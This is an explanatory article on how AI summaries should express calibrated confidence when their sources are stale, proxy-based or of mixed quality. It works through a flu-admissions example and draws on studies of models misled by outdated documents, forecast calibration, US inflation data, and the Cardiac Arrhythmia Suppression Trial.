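# How AI systems should report confidence when they summarize stale, proxy and mixed-quality data

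## What a headline judgment is made of and what its confidence means

People now give a language model several documents and ask for one answer. A health officer asks whether flu admissions have passed a danger level, a doctor whether a treatment works, a manager whether company policy allows a contract term. The model writes a summary that opens with the headline judgment, the single conclusion it has to draw from several inputs.

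The inputs to a headline judgment rarely deserve equal trust. One may be a careful count from last month, another a rough figure from this morning, and a third a proxy that tracks the quantity without measuring it directly. The headline still conveys some degree of confidence, even when it doesn't express that confidence as a number. A hospital manager would act differently on "admissions are above 100" than on "admissions may be above 100".

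AI assistants have handled this badly in public tests. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to news questions and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, so the rate is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The individual cases are still useful because they show each fault in a simple form.

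### What can be wrong with an input

The target is the quantity or fact the reader wants to know now. One question in the EBU study was how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. The target there is the toll as known on the day of asking, not the toll in an article from the first week. Nearly half the answers to that question had significant problems, not counting problems with sourcing. Analysts at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, noticed that assistants often merged articles from different dates into one story.

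A stale input is information that was correct when someone recorded it but may no longer be. When someone asked Copilot whether bird flu was a worry, it answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Staleness depends on an input's as-of date, the date it describes, which can be earlier than its publication date. For example, a yearbook published in June may describe the previous December.

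Rules and recommendations also have a validity interval, the period during which they apply. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) gives the example of the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts deferred to federal agencies for four decades until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. The same memo explaining *Chevron* is good evidence about the law in 2020 but bad evidence about the law in 2025.

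A proxy is something people measure in place of the target because it is easier to observe. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, wanted to measure how certain a text sounds to human readers. Asking enough readers about every text would have cost too much, so they used a language model's judgments as a proxy and checked them against those of 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking, the model's judgments correlated with the human consensus at 0.47, and the average individual's at 0.34. The model was therefore a better proxy than one randomly chosen person, but its judgments still fell well short of perfect agreement with the consensus.

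Source quality is how reliable a source is for the kind of claim being made. In the EBU study, Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports. The Yle analysts complained more generally that assistants presented blogs and social media posts alongside established news organizations without indicating that their credibility differed.

Shared origin is harder to spot, because each input can look fine by itself. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war". His actual words were "a very stupid thing to do". Several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the Radio-Canada journalist who checked the answer thought the misquotation probably came from those reports. However many outlets repeated the phrase, they would all be reporting one remark. A report's evidence lineage is its path from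 the original observation to the model, and treating reports that share an origin as independent is double counting.

Many of these inputs reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a collection for documents relevant to the question, and the model answers from those documents as well as from what it learned in training. The search typically matches documents by meaning, which is a poor guide to their age. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions resemble the question almost equally, so without date information the search cannot determine which one is in force.

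### An example: are flu admissions above 100?

Suppose a health officer wants to know whether a city's weekly flu admissions exceed 100, and the model has four documents.

| Input | Figure for weekly admissions | Standard deviation | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official count | 90 | 5 | Five weeks old |
| Pharmacy-sales index | 120 (implied) | None given | Measures sales, not admissions |
| First news report | 130 | 20 | Repeats a hospital statement |
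| Second news report | 130 | 20 | Repeats the same hospital statement |

The standard deviation (sd) measures the typical error. If errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them are smaller than one sd and about 95% are smaller than two.

The most precise input, the patient count, is five weeks old. Its sd of 5 covers errors in counting that week's patients, not changes in flu admissions since then. The index has no sd, so anyone using it has to estimate how closely sales follow admissions. Three of the four documents support a figure above 100, but the four draw on only three sources: the count, the index and one hospital statement.

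The officer's question has a yes-or-no answer but the inputs are quantities, so the width of the final estimate matters as much as its middle. A model that gets the width wrong will get the headline's confidence wrong even if the middle is right. In a different city where the best estimate is 110 admissions, the probability that admissions exceed 100 is about 98% if the standard deviation is 5, but about 69% if it is 20.

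### Three meanings of "confidence"

Suppose the model writes that admissions are "probably" above 100. Readers could take that word in at least three ways.

They could take the confidence as the probability that the headline is true. This is the simplest meaning, and the one the officer needs if she has to decide today whether to open another ward.

They could also take it to describe how well founded that probability is, meaning how far new evidence could move it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, illustrate the difference with a coin. If someone starts out thinking every bias equally likely and then sees k heads in n tosses, their probability of heads on the next toss should be (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses gives 50%, and so do twenty heads in forty. If the next toss lands heads, the first estimate rises to 3/5, or 60%, while the second rises only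 to 22/43, or about 51%. Li and colleagues call the current prediction a belief's content. A belief's weight is the number of new observations it is worth.

The idea predates computers. John Maynard Keynes observed in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter reprinted in his collected writings in 1978, that new evidence can lower the probability of a conclusion but always adds to its weight. He admitted that he was unsure how important this was. His doubt is reasonable, because if the officer must make a single decision now and can learn nothing further, she needs only the probability. Weight matters when she can wait a day or order a fresh count, because a 70% based on little evidence may be more worth checking than one based on a lot.

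Applying the idea of weight to documents instead of coins calls for two cautions. First, weight depends on what is being estimated. The official flu count is heavy evidence about a past week but much lighter evidence about the current one. Second, Keynes's measure and the coin measure can move in opposite directions. A reader who learns that both news reports repeat one hospital statement knows more than before but should hold her estimate less firmly.

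A reader also cannot tell from a model's percentage how much weight the model gives to earlier evidence. Li and colleagues showed nine models evidence about a coin, added new tosses, and measured how far the estimates moved. They computed the weight as w = m × a/S, where m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final estimate still follows the old proportion of heads, and S is how strongly it follows the new one. For an ideal reasoner who sees 64 tosses and then 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64. Depending on the model, 64 tosses listed one by one carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new ones, and the same tosses given as totals carried as much as 9 to 151. Larger models came no closer to 64 than small ones. Having the model reason first and write the counts into its text brought w to between 58 and 67 in either form. Coin tosses are far tidier than a folder of reports,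 but summarizing reports involves the same kind of step as replacing a list of tosses with totals.

The third meaning is faithfulness to the certainty the sources expressed. Belem and colleagues compare the certainty a text expresses before and after a model rewrites it, and count any difference as distortion. In one of their cases, a radiology report lists chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and the model's paraphrase states it as the explanation. This is certainty inflation, in which a rewrite or summary sounds more certain than its source. Most of the models they tested raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The comparison does not check whether the patient has the disease.

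Researchers use "calibration" and "faithfulness" inconsistently, which makes the literature easy to misread. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist with six questions under the label "Certainty Calibration", all about whether a summary keeps its source's hedges and attributions. These questions test faithfulness to the source rather than calibration in the usual sense, which is measured by comparing stated confidence with outcomes.

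"Faithful" has a second meaning. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls a response faithful if its wording matches the model's confidence, which researchers estimate by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers contradict each other. If nine answers in ten are compatible with the first, the model's confidence in it is 0.9. But a model that reads the four flu documents twenty times could answer "above 100" every time, which would put its confidence at 1.0 even though the two news reports rely on the same hospital statement.

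Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, suggest always recording whose uncertainty is being expressed, which prevents much of this confusion. In their example, an assistant must decide whether a contractor can have an exception for a laptop purchase, but the passages it retrieved cover only employees. Doubt about whether those passages are enough belongs to the retrieval system, even though the model may easily draft an answer from them.

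### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often statements made with that confidence prove true. It has to be judged over many statements, because one false headline at 90% confidence doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated. If a model writes ten headlines with 90% confidence in each and seven are true, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on those ten.

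The usual way to measure this is the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over cases. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, each of the seven true headlines scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the three false ones scores 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is 0.25. If the model had put 70% on every headline, it would have scored 0.21. Putting 50% on every headline would also have scored 0.25, so overclaiming cancelled out what the model gained by being right more often than not.

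Because the error is squared, a model minimizes its expected penalty by stating the probability it believes. If the true probability is p and the model states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The choice of q affects only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that the plain distance between forecast and outcome lacks this property. If the true probability is 70%, a forecaster scored on plain distance has an expected penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

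Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, designed the score so that weather forecasters would gain nothing by gaming it. He wrote that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". His version adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of the modern 0 to 1. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who said "30%" every time would have scored 0.42.

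That unskilled forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone is not enough. Kolassa splits the score into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for telling likely cases from unlikely ones, and a term for how hard the events are to predict. In his example of 64 forecasts, these are 0.012, 0.061 and 0.249, for a total score of 0.199. A summarizing model should tell likely cases from unlikely ones as well as be well calibrated. Its confidence should have evidence sensitivity, meaning that it changes when the evidence gets better or worse.

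### Faithful to a source that is too sure

A summary that preserves its source's confidence exactly will still be miscalibrated if the source is. The Irish Times (2024) reported on a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, in which professional forecasters were on average 53% confident and right 23% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were right about two thirds of the time. A model that repeats the 53% figure has summarized the source accurately, but if it assigned 53% to every forecast, its Brier score would be about 0.27, compared with 0.18 if it assigned 23% (lower is better).

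Ranges have the same problem. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people's 90% intervals contain the truth as little as half the time. Under a bell curve, that worst case means the real standard deviation is about 2.4 times the one the person had in mind. The flu example assumes that the stated standard deviation of 20 is accurate, but a real hospital's figure might not be.

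The model should report the forecasters' number and its own doubt separately, as in "The forecasters put the chance at 53%, but forecasts made with that much confidence have come true far less often." If it quietly substituted its own number, the reader would take the model's doubt for the forecasters' and could not check either. The claim about past forecasts needs a track record from comparable forecasts. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes work by the economist Marco Del Negro on professional forecasts from 1982 to 2022. He found the forecasters fairly accurate about the near term and overconfident about a year or two ahead, so a discount that suits their two-year forecasts would be too harsh on the ones for next quarter.

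## Stale inputs: turning age into uncertainty

The official flu count is five weeks old, and its standard deviation of 5 doesn't account for changes since then. A model that uses the count to estimate this week's admissions has to add uncertainty for those changes. How much it should add depends on how flu admissions change over time.

### Quantities that drift

The simplest model is a random walk, in which admissions move up or down by a random amount each week, with no overall direction and no link between one week's move and the next. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is easiest to work with here because the variances of independent errors add up:

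variance now = measurement variance + weeks elapsed × weekly drift variance

Suppose we estimate admissions at 90 from a count with an sd of 5, and admissions drift with an sd of 10 a week. The variance starts at 5² = 25 and grows by 10² = 100 each week, so after five weeks it is 25 + 5 × 100 = 525, which gives an sd of about 23. The best estimate is still 90, but the chance that admissions exceed 100, judging from this count alone, has risen from about 2% to about 33%.

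Almost all of that uncertainty comes from age. Even a perfect count would have an sd of 22.4 after five weeks, so counting more carefully would hardly have helped. By the fourth week, the count is less reliable than a fresh figure with an sd of 20.

A random walk is the wrong model when the quantity has a known direction, as flu admissions often do early in the season. The estimate should then shift as well as widen. If a second city has the same count and the same drift, but its admissions are growing by 5 a week, its best estimate is now 115, and the chance that admissions are above 100 is 74%.

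The random walk's uncertainty also grows without limit. After a year, the formula gives the flu count an sd of 72, which implies an 11% chance of fewer than zero admissions. Over longer periods, many quantities tend to return to a usual level. For example, suppose a helpline averages 200 calls a day with a long-run sd of 30, and half of any departure from the average remains a week later. If the helpline logged exactly 260 calls one day, the best estimate for a week later is 230, with an sd of 26. After three weeks, it is about 208, with an sd just under 30.

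In general, if V is the long-run variance and f is the share of a departure that remains after one week, an estimate based on an exact reading t weeks old has a variance of V × (1 − f²ᵗ). As the reading ages, the variance levels off at V and the estimate should return to the usual level, as if there were no reading.

### Facts that can change

Other inputs are facts that either hold or don't, such as who runs a company or whether its policy allows a certain contract term. If such a fact has a 10% chance of changing each year, the chance that it has not changed in three years is 0.9³, or 73%. That chance falls below half during the seventh year. This calculation assumes the same risk every year, so it doesn't suit facts like who holds an elected office, where a change is unlikely until the term ends and then quite likely.

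Designers of memory systems for AI agents have begun to use ageing rules of this kind, but they disagree about what value confidence should decay towards. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system that by default halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days, so 90% becomes 45% after a month and about 11% after three. The reduced figure may work as a weight for deciding which memories to fetch, but it makes little sense as a probability, because a month-old note that someone lives in Oslo doesn't mean they have probably moved.

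*PersonaTree* (2026) instead moves the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of each fact toward a baseline, at a rate that depends on the type of fact. If the baseline is 50%, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) falls to 75% (3 to 1) when its log-odds have halved. Facts that ought to persist can have a decay rate of zero. This is closer to what a summary needs, if someone has chosen a sensible baseline and rate.

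### Finding the rate of change

Past data on a quantity give its drift rate. For example, someone could measure how much the official flu counts from earlier weeks differ from one week to the next. Each difference includes the counting errors from both weeks as well as the real change, so the variance of those errors has to be subtracted. If the differences had a variance of 150 and each count had an error variance of 25, subtracting 2 × 25 would leave 100, which is a weekly drift with a standard deviation of 10.

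Comparing counts over longer gaps tests whether the random walk is a fair description. If it is, the difference between counts five weeks apart should have a variance of 5 × 100 + 50 = 550. A much smaller variance suggests that admissions return to a usual level, and a much larger one suggests a trend. The history should also come from the relevant part of the year, since flu admissions barely change in August.

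For yes/no facts, the equivalent is to count how often similar facts have changed. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) describes an early system that predicted how long a fact would last and used that to adjust a model's confidence. This improved calibration on a set of 322 questions. The paper warns that the system may stay confident when a fact that usually lasts a decade changes after one year. Even a well-calibrated system will sometimes be wrong in this way.

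A model could also guess the rate of change from the question. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorted 4,031 questions into 12 classes by how often their answers change, from within an hour to never. A language model assigned the labels, and graduate students who checked 240 of them agreed with 76%. The paper then tested whether six open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, could classify the questions without any examples. The best scores were 40% for picking the exact class and 76% for coming within one class.

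Being one class off can matter a lot. If "a year" means an average life of one year and "a few years" means four, a three-year-old answer has a 5% chance of still being true in the first case and 47% in the second. For more than a quarter of the questions, the rate of change also depended on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games and then not at all for years.

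When the rate of drift is unknown, the model can try several plausible rates and see how the headline changes. For the flu count, a weekly drift standard deviation of 5 gives a 21% chance that admissions are above 100, and a standard deviation of 20 gives 41%. The count by itself therefore supports "probably not above 100" across that range, but not a precise percentage.

For a yes/no fact, the coin formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) gives a starting estimate of the chance of a change in the next year, where k is the number of changes in the past n years. If a rule has gone eight years without a change, that chance is 1/10. The chance of three more years without a change is 75%, slightly higher than 0.9³ (about 73%), because each further year without a change is evidence that the rule is durable.

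### New releases with old data: US inflation in November 2025

All of these calculations need the input's as-of date, which a recent publication date can hide, even in official statistics.

A government shutdown stopped the US Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting prices in October 2025. The bureau filled the gap by carrying forward the last prices it had, according to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. Prices for most goods and services came from September, but rents came from April because the bureau divides its sample of homes into six groups and surveys each group only twice a year.

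Price indexes for most goods and services caught up once the bureau had November prices, because comparing those with September's captured two months of change. The rent index did not, because the bureau calculates each month's rent change from one group of homes and applies it to the previous month's index. October's change came out as zero, so the bureau applied November's change to a level that was probably too low. The error would last until April 2026, when collectors returned to the October group.

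The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2025), published on December 18, put inflation over the 12 months to November at 2.7%, down from 3.0% in September. Economists had expected 3.1%, according to KSL's *US annual consumer prices increase less than expected in November*. Diane Swonk, chief economist at KPMG, told Fortune (2025) that the November figure was "a wacky number." Housing makes up more than 40% of the core index, which excludes food and energy.

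*Counterfactual imputation approaches for the housing component of the October 2025 CPI*, a May 2026 paper by Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, estimated the size of the error by filling in October's rents with four other methods, such as using November's change or extending the same homes' past trend. Published rent inflation for November was 2.96%, while the alternatives gave between 3.21% and 3.50%. The gap stayed about the same through March and almost disappeared in April, as the bureau had predicted.

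The effect on overall inflation was smaller. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, thought data problems had lowered the November reading by about a tenth of a percentage point, The Spokesman-Review reported. If he was right, those problems explain only part of the gap between 2.7% and the 3.1% economists expected. In addition to the problem of carried-forward rents, Econbrowser's *Mysteries of the CPI Release* points out that collectors worked only in the second half of November, when holiday sales are common.

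In this case, using old data produced an error with a known direction. The bureau notes that carrying prices forward tends to understate inflation when prices are generally rising. A good summary of the release would therefore put its estimate slightly above 2.7% and widen the range. The bureau's standard error for a one-month change in the overall index is 0.03 percentage points, but like the sd of 5 on the flu count, it leaves out the effect of using old data.

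The release's opening paragraph mentioned that October's survey data were missing, so a model that read the whole paragraph had reason to look further. Relying only on the release date would have led it to treat every price as recent.

### Old rules and validity intervals

The age of a rule or recommendation gives only a rough idea of whether its validity interval has ended. A 20-year-old regulation may still be in force, and last month's travel advice may have lapsed.

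Ahmed and colleagues tested how models respond to outdated documents, using 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed, as with the *Chevron* doctrine. Of these, 87 came from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from platform policy. Each case had a question, a current answer, a superseded answer, and a short dated document supporting each answer. The researchers counted a model as misled only if it answered correctly without a document and then failed after reading the outdated one.

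A single outdated document, under a neutral heading that gave only the year, overturned 37% of the correct medical answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 30% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 75% and 66%.

Larger models were not consistently better. Under the "follow the document" prompt, Llama-3.1-70B lost 58 of its 64 correct medical answers (91%) but only 7 of its 42 correct software answers (17%). These were the highest and lowest loss rates across the four open models and four fields. When the models received the current document instead, they corrected at least 97% of the medical answers they had previously got wrong. They mostly followed whatever document they were given, whether or not it was current.

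The current and outdated documents differed in content, so Ahmed and colleagues ran a second experiment in which only the date of the question changed. They used 50 reversals for which official sources showed exactly when the old guidance ended. Each model saw the same old document twice, once with a question dated before the guidance ended and once with a question dated after, and chose between the old and new answers. Some prompts gave only the dates, while others also stated when the guidance stopped applying.

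The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model chose the old answer while it was valid than after it had expired. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in prose | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

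The large models could apply an end date almost perfectly once they had one, but they rarely worked out from the dates alone that the guidance had expired.

The poor results with dates alone are partly due to missing information. A date shows how old a rule is, but not whether anyone has replaced it. If similar rules have a 10% chance of changing each year, a three-year-old rule still has a 73% chance of applying, and a model that must choose one answer should choose the old one. The experiment recorded choices, not confidence, so it can't distinguish a model that ignored the rule's age from one whose confidence fell from 99% to 73%. Missing information is probably not the whole explanation, because the four models often knew about the change. With no document, they answered 61% to 74% of the recent medical questions correctly.

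Asking a model to flag outdated documents doesn't fix this. Llama-3.1-8B labeled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt instructed it to follow the document, it got 35 of 53 questions wrong, even though it had labeled every one of those documents superseded. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information conflicts with an assistant's stored memories. Models that recognized a memory as outdated also sometimes failed to act on the update.

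Ranking documents partly by date before the model reads them helps a little. Ahmed and colleagues gave a search system one current and two outdated documents per case. They scored each document half on similarity to the question and half on recency, with a small bonus for wording that indicated it replaced earlier guidance. With correct dates, this reduced the share of previously correct answers that became wrong by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law, but more than half still became wrong. Without dates, the gains mostly disappeared, and with wrong dates the system never ranked the current document first.

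Storing an end date with each rule therefore looks more useful than ranking rules by recency, at least for large models. But someone has to notice when a rule ends and update the record. If nobody does, the model still has to estimate how likely it is that the rule still applies.

### Results on newer models

The four open models in these experiments date from 2024. Ahmed and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two DeepSeek models, but mainly on how well they knew recent medical reversals without documents. In June 2026 the researchers ran a smaller test on GPT-5.5, which answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly without help. One outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine (89%) and 12 of 46 in law (26%). It also overturned 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, but those samples are too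 small to say much about.

Newer models do better when they are also given the current document. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), Hu, Singh and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 144 questions about fast-changing facts. It answered 70.8% correctly when it saw only the right evidence and 64.6% when the researchers added outdated pages. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when the mix included pages, often newer ones, that answered a slightly different question. It dropped to 43.1% when the researchers also added fabricated claims and old pages with new dates.

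The model may be worse at judging whether a claim still holds than its modest loss of accuracy from outdated pages suggests, because picking the most recent page was usually enough to answer correctly. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates on the correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points.

A document can also carry a download date, which doesn't show how old its contents are. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, each with its revision date. They also gave each version a download date, one matching the date in the question and the other a day later, and then swapped the two. When the matching date moved to the older version, the accuracy of five open models fell by 38 to 51 percentage points. Telling the models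 to ignore download dates barely helped. The effect almost disappeared when both download dates were months after the date in the question.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 percentage points in the same test, so the strongest models of late 2026 seem to have largely overcome this confusion. But they had both versions of the page to compare. GPT-5.5 did badly on medical questions when it saw only the outdated document, and a search can easily return only that document.

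## Proxy inputs: the gap between what was measured and what was asked

The difficulty with the pharmacy-sales index is converting sales into admissions, not the age of the data. The usual method is to fit a straight line to past weeks that have figures for both, then read off the admissions that correspond to this week's sales. That conversion can go wrong in four ways.

| Source of error | How it could arise in the index |
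|---|---|
| Noise | The index covers only some pharmacies, and a different sample would give a slightly different figure |
| Imperfect association | People buy the same medicines for colds, and some flu patients reach hospital without buying any |
| Bias | The past admissions figures left out a children's hospital, so the line gives too low a number every week |
| Changed relation | The line comes from earlier winters, and more people now buy medicine online |

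Someone who knows the size of a bias can shift the estimate to correct for it. Other errors, and any bias of unknown size, make the estimate less certain.

### What a correlation leaves open

The usual measure of how closely a proxy follows its target is the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the target varies with a standard deviation of σ. The best straight-line predictions from the proxy then have a variance of r²σ². The prediction errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, since otherwise a different line would predict better, so the two variances add up to the total:

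σ² = r²σ² + error variance

error variance = (1 − r²)σ²

A proxy that has a correlation of 0.8 with its target, which most people would call strong, still leaves 36% of the target's variance unexplained and 60% of its standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.5, 87% of the standard deviation remains. Halving the standard deviation takes a correlation of about 0.87.

The formula accounts for both noise and imperfect association, because both lower r. It doesn't account for bias, because adding 50 to every reading leaves r unchanged. It also doesn't account for changes in the relation after r was calculated.

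The correlation also depends on which cases it was calculated from. Suppose admissions in a larger city vary over the year with an sd of 100, and a proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with them, so the errors in its predictions have an sd of 60. Much of that correlation comes from both figures being high in winter and low in summer. If admissions vary with an sd of 75 among winter weeks, and the prediction errors stay the same size, the correlation within winter is only 0.6. A model that took the 0.8 from a report and applied it to the winter weeks would estimate the sd of the errors at 45 when it is 60.

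### The pharmacy index

In the flu example, the index predicts 120 admissions, and its past predictions missed with an sd of 20. That residual sd already includes noise and imperfect association, which affected the past weeks too. It leaves out the possibility that the relation between sales and admissions has since changed. Suppose that adds an error with an sd of 15. If there is no known bias and the errors are independent,

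variance = 20² + 15² = 400 + 225 = 625

and the sd is 25. Judging from the index alone, the chance that admissions exceed 100 is 79%. Without the allowance for a changed relation, it would be 84%. The index is slightly weaker evidence about this week than the five-week-old count, which had an sd of about 23 once it included drift.

Someone with records from several winters can estimate the 15 by leaving out one winter at a time, fitting the line to the rest, and averaging its misses in the winter left out. Averages of +18, −12, −15, +14 and −5, for example, would give an sd of about 15. The 20 should then describe only how weekly misses scatter around each winter's own average, or the change between winters would count twice. With records from just one winter, the 15 is a judgment call, and the reader should know that.

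### Why more proxy data helps so little

Suppose 144 of the index's residual variance of 400 is noise from sampling only some pharmacies, and the other 256 comes from sales and admissions diverging for other reasons. Covering four times as many pharmacies would cut the noise to 36. The total variance would fall from 625 to 36 + 256 + 225 = 517, and the sd from 25 to 22.7. Covering every pharmacy in the city would lower the sd only to 21.9 and raise the chance that admissions exceed 100 from 79% to 82%.

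A large sample can make the headline worse if its publisher reports only the sampling error. With four times as many pharmacies, that error would be 6 admissions. A model that used 6 as the standard deviation of the whole estimate would report more than 99.9% confidence that admissions were above 100.

Reducing the other errors requires different data. A second proxy, such as calls to a flu helpline, can improve the association by picking up patients the first one misses. A few recent weeks of both sales and actual admissions would show whether the relation between them had changed and, if the admissions figures were complete, would also reveal any bias.

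### When people respond to the proxy

The relation can also change when people react to the proxy itself. If newspapers report that pharmacies are running out of flu medicine, healthy families may stock up, which would raise sales but not admissions.

A proxy tends to become less useful once people have a reason to push it up, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. AI benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models, are a current example. Their scores are proxies for abilities such as mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites research showing that selective reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes.

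If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will on average be too high by about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. Someone who sees only the published score can't correct this selection bias.

Combining many benchmarks doesn't necessarily solve this. When Kearns applied a standard statistical method for finding the abilities behind a large set of scores, the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size.

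### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Medical researchers use the term "surrogate" for a proxy that stands in for the outcome they care about. In one of the best-documented failures of a surrogate, the proxy was extra heartbeats. People who have them after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so drugs that suppress them looked like a way to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this with three drugs. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients entered a first phase in which doctors looked for a drug that improved each patient's measured heart rhythm. They found one for 1,727 patients (75%), and only those patients were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo in the main phase.

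After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped both drugs. In the final analysis, which Journal Watch (1991) summarized, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died, or about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated.

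The link between extra heartbeats and death was real, but it came from observing patients, and the doctors were asking what would happen if they changed the beats. A drug's effect on survival is the sum of its effects through the extra beats and through every other route. Measuring the beats doesn't measure the effects through other routes, so no correlation between beats and deaths, however high, could have ruled out this result. Slightly widening the range around the estimate wouldn't have been enough either, because the expected benefit turned out to be a harm.

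Before the trial, an honest headline would have been that the drugs suppress extra beats in most patients, but nobody knows whether this prevents deaths. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, marks down evidence that is indirect in this way. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that many drugs that received accelerated approval in the United States on surrogate evidence never reached full approval after trials that measured clinical outcomes.

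The trial's result can become a proxy too. The trial included only patients who had had a heart attack within the previous two years. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then applied the finding to people with other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle, without direct data on them. A model asked whether flecainide is safe for such a patient should treat the trial as a reason for concern but allow for the difference between that patient and those in the trial. *SurroPilot* (2026) points out that even within one disease, a surrogate may be valid for some groups of patients and much less so for others.

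Researchers now also use AI to produce surrogates. In one design that *Artificial intelligence surrogates* examines, they train a model on untreated patients to predict a clinical outcome from measurements such as heart traces. They then run the model on treated patients' measurements from before and after treatment, and take the change in the predicted outcome as the treatment's effect. This repeats the step that failed with the heart drugs, because the model learned how the measurements relate to the outcome from people who weren't taking the treatment. The model can therefore be very accurate on untreated patients and still be a bad surrogate.

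### Measures made by language models

Researchers also use language models to turn text into numbers, such as a score for how worried an organization is about AI. Such a score has construct validity, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines it, if it measures the phenomenon it is supposed to measure.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tested this on the European Commission's consultation about regulating AI. The 348 submissions they used came from organizations and individuals who had also answered survey questions about their concerns. They ran a language model, Qwen3.5-397b, five times on each submission to score it from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and support for explainable AI.

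The five readings agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But the scores' correlations with the survey answers were only 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights, and even the highest leaves 97% of the variance unexplained. The rights score also correlated almost as well with the survey's explainability question (0.16) as with its rights question, so it may have reflected general concern about AI. More readings could only have reduced the noise, which was already very low.

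Part of the explanation is that the two methods measured different things. The model's prompt was "Does the text talk about safety risks?", while the survey measured how concerned people were. Almost everyone who mentioned safety expressed concern about it, so the model's scores barely distinguished mild worry from strong worry.

The gap also differed between groups. On a standardized scale, business associations scored 1.0 higher in their texts than in their survey answers, and public authorities scored 0.7 lower, so a single correction for bias would not work for both. If someone asked which groups worry most about AI, a summary that used only the submissions would probably rank business associations too high, judging by the survey. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey as the truth, because people also slant their survey answers. If the question were which groups emphasize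 AI risks in public, the submissions would be direct evidence.

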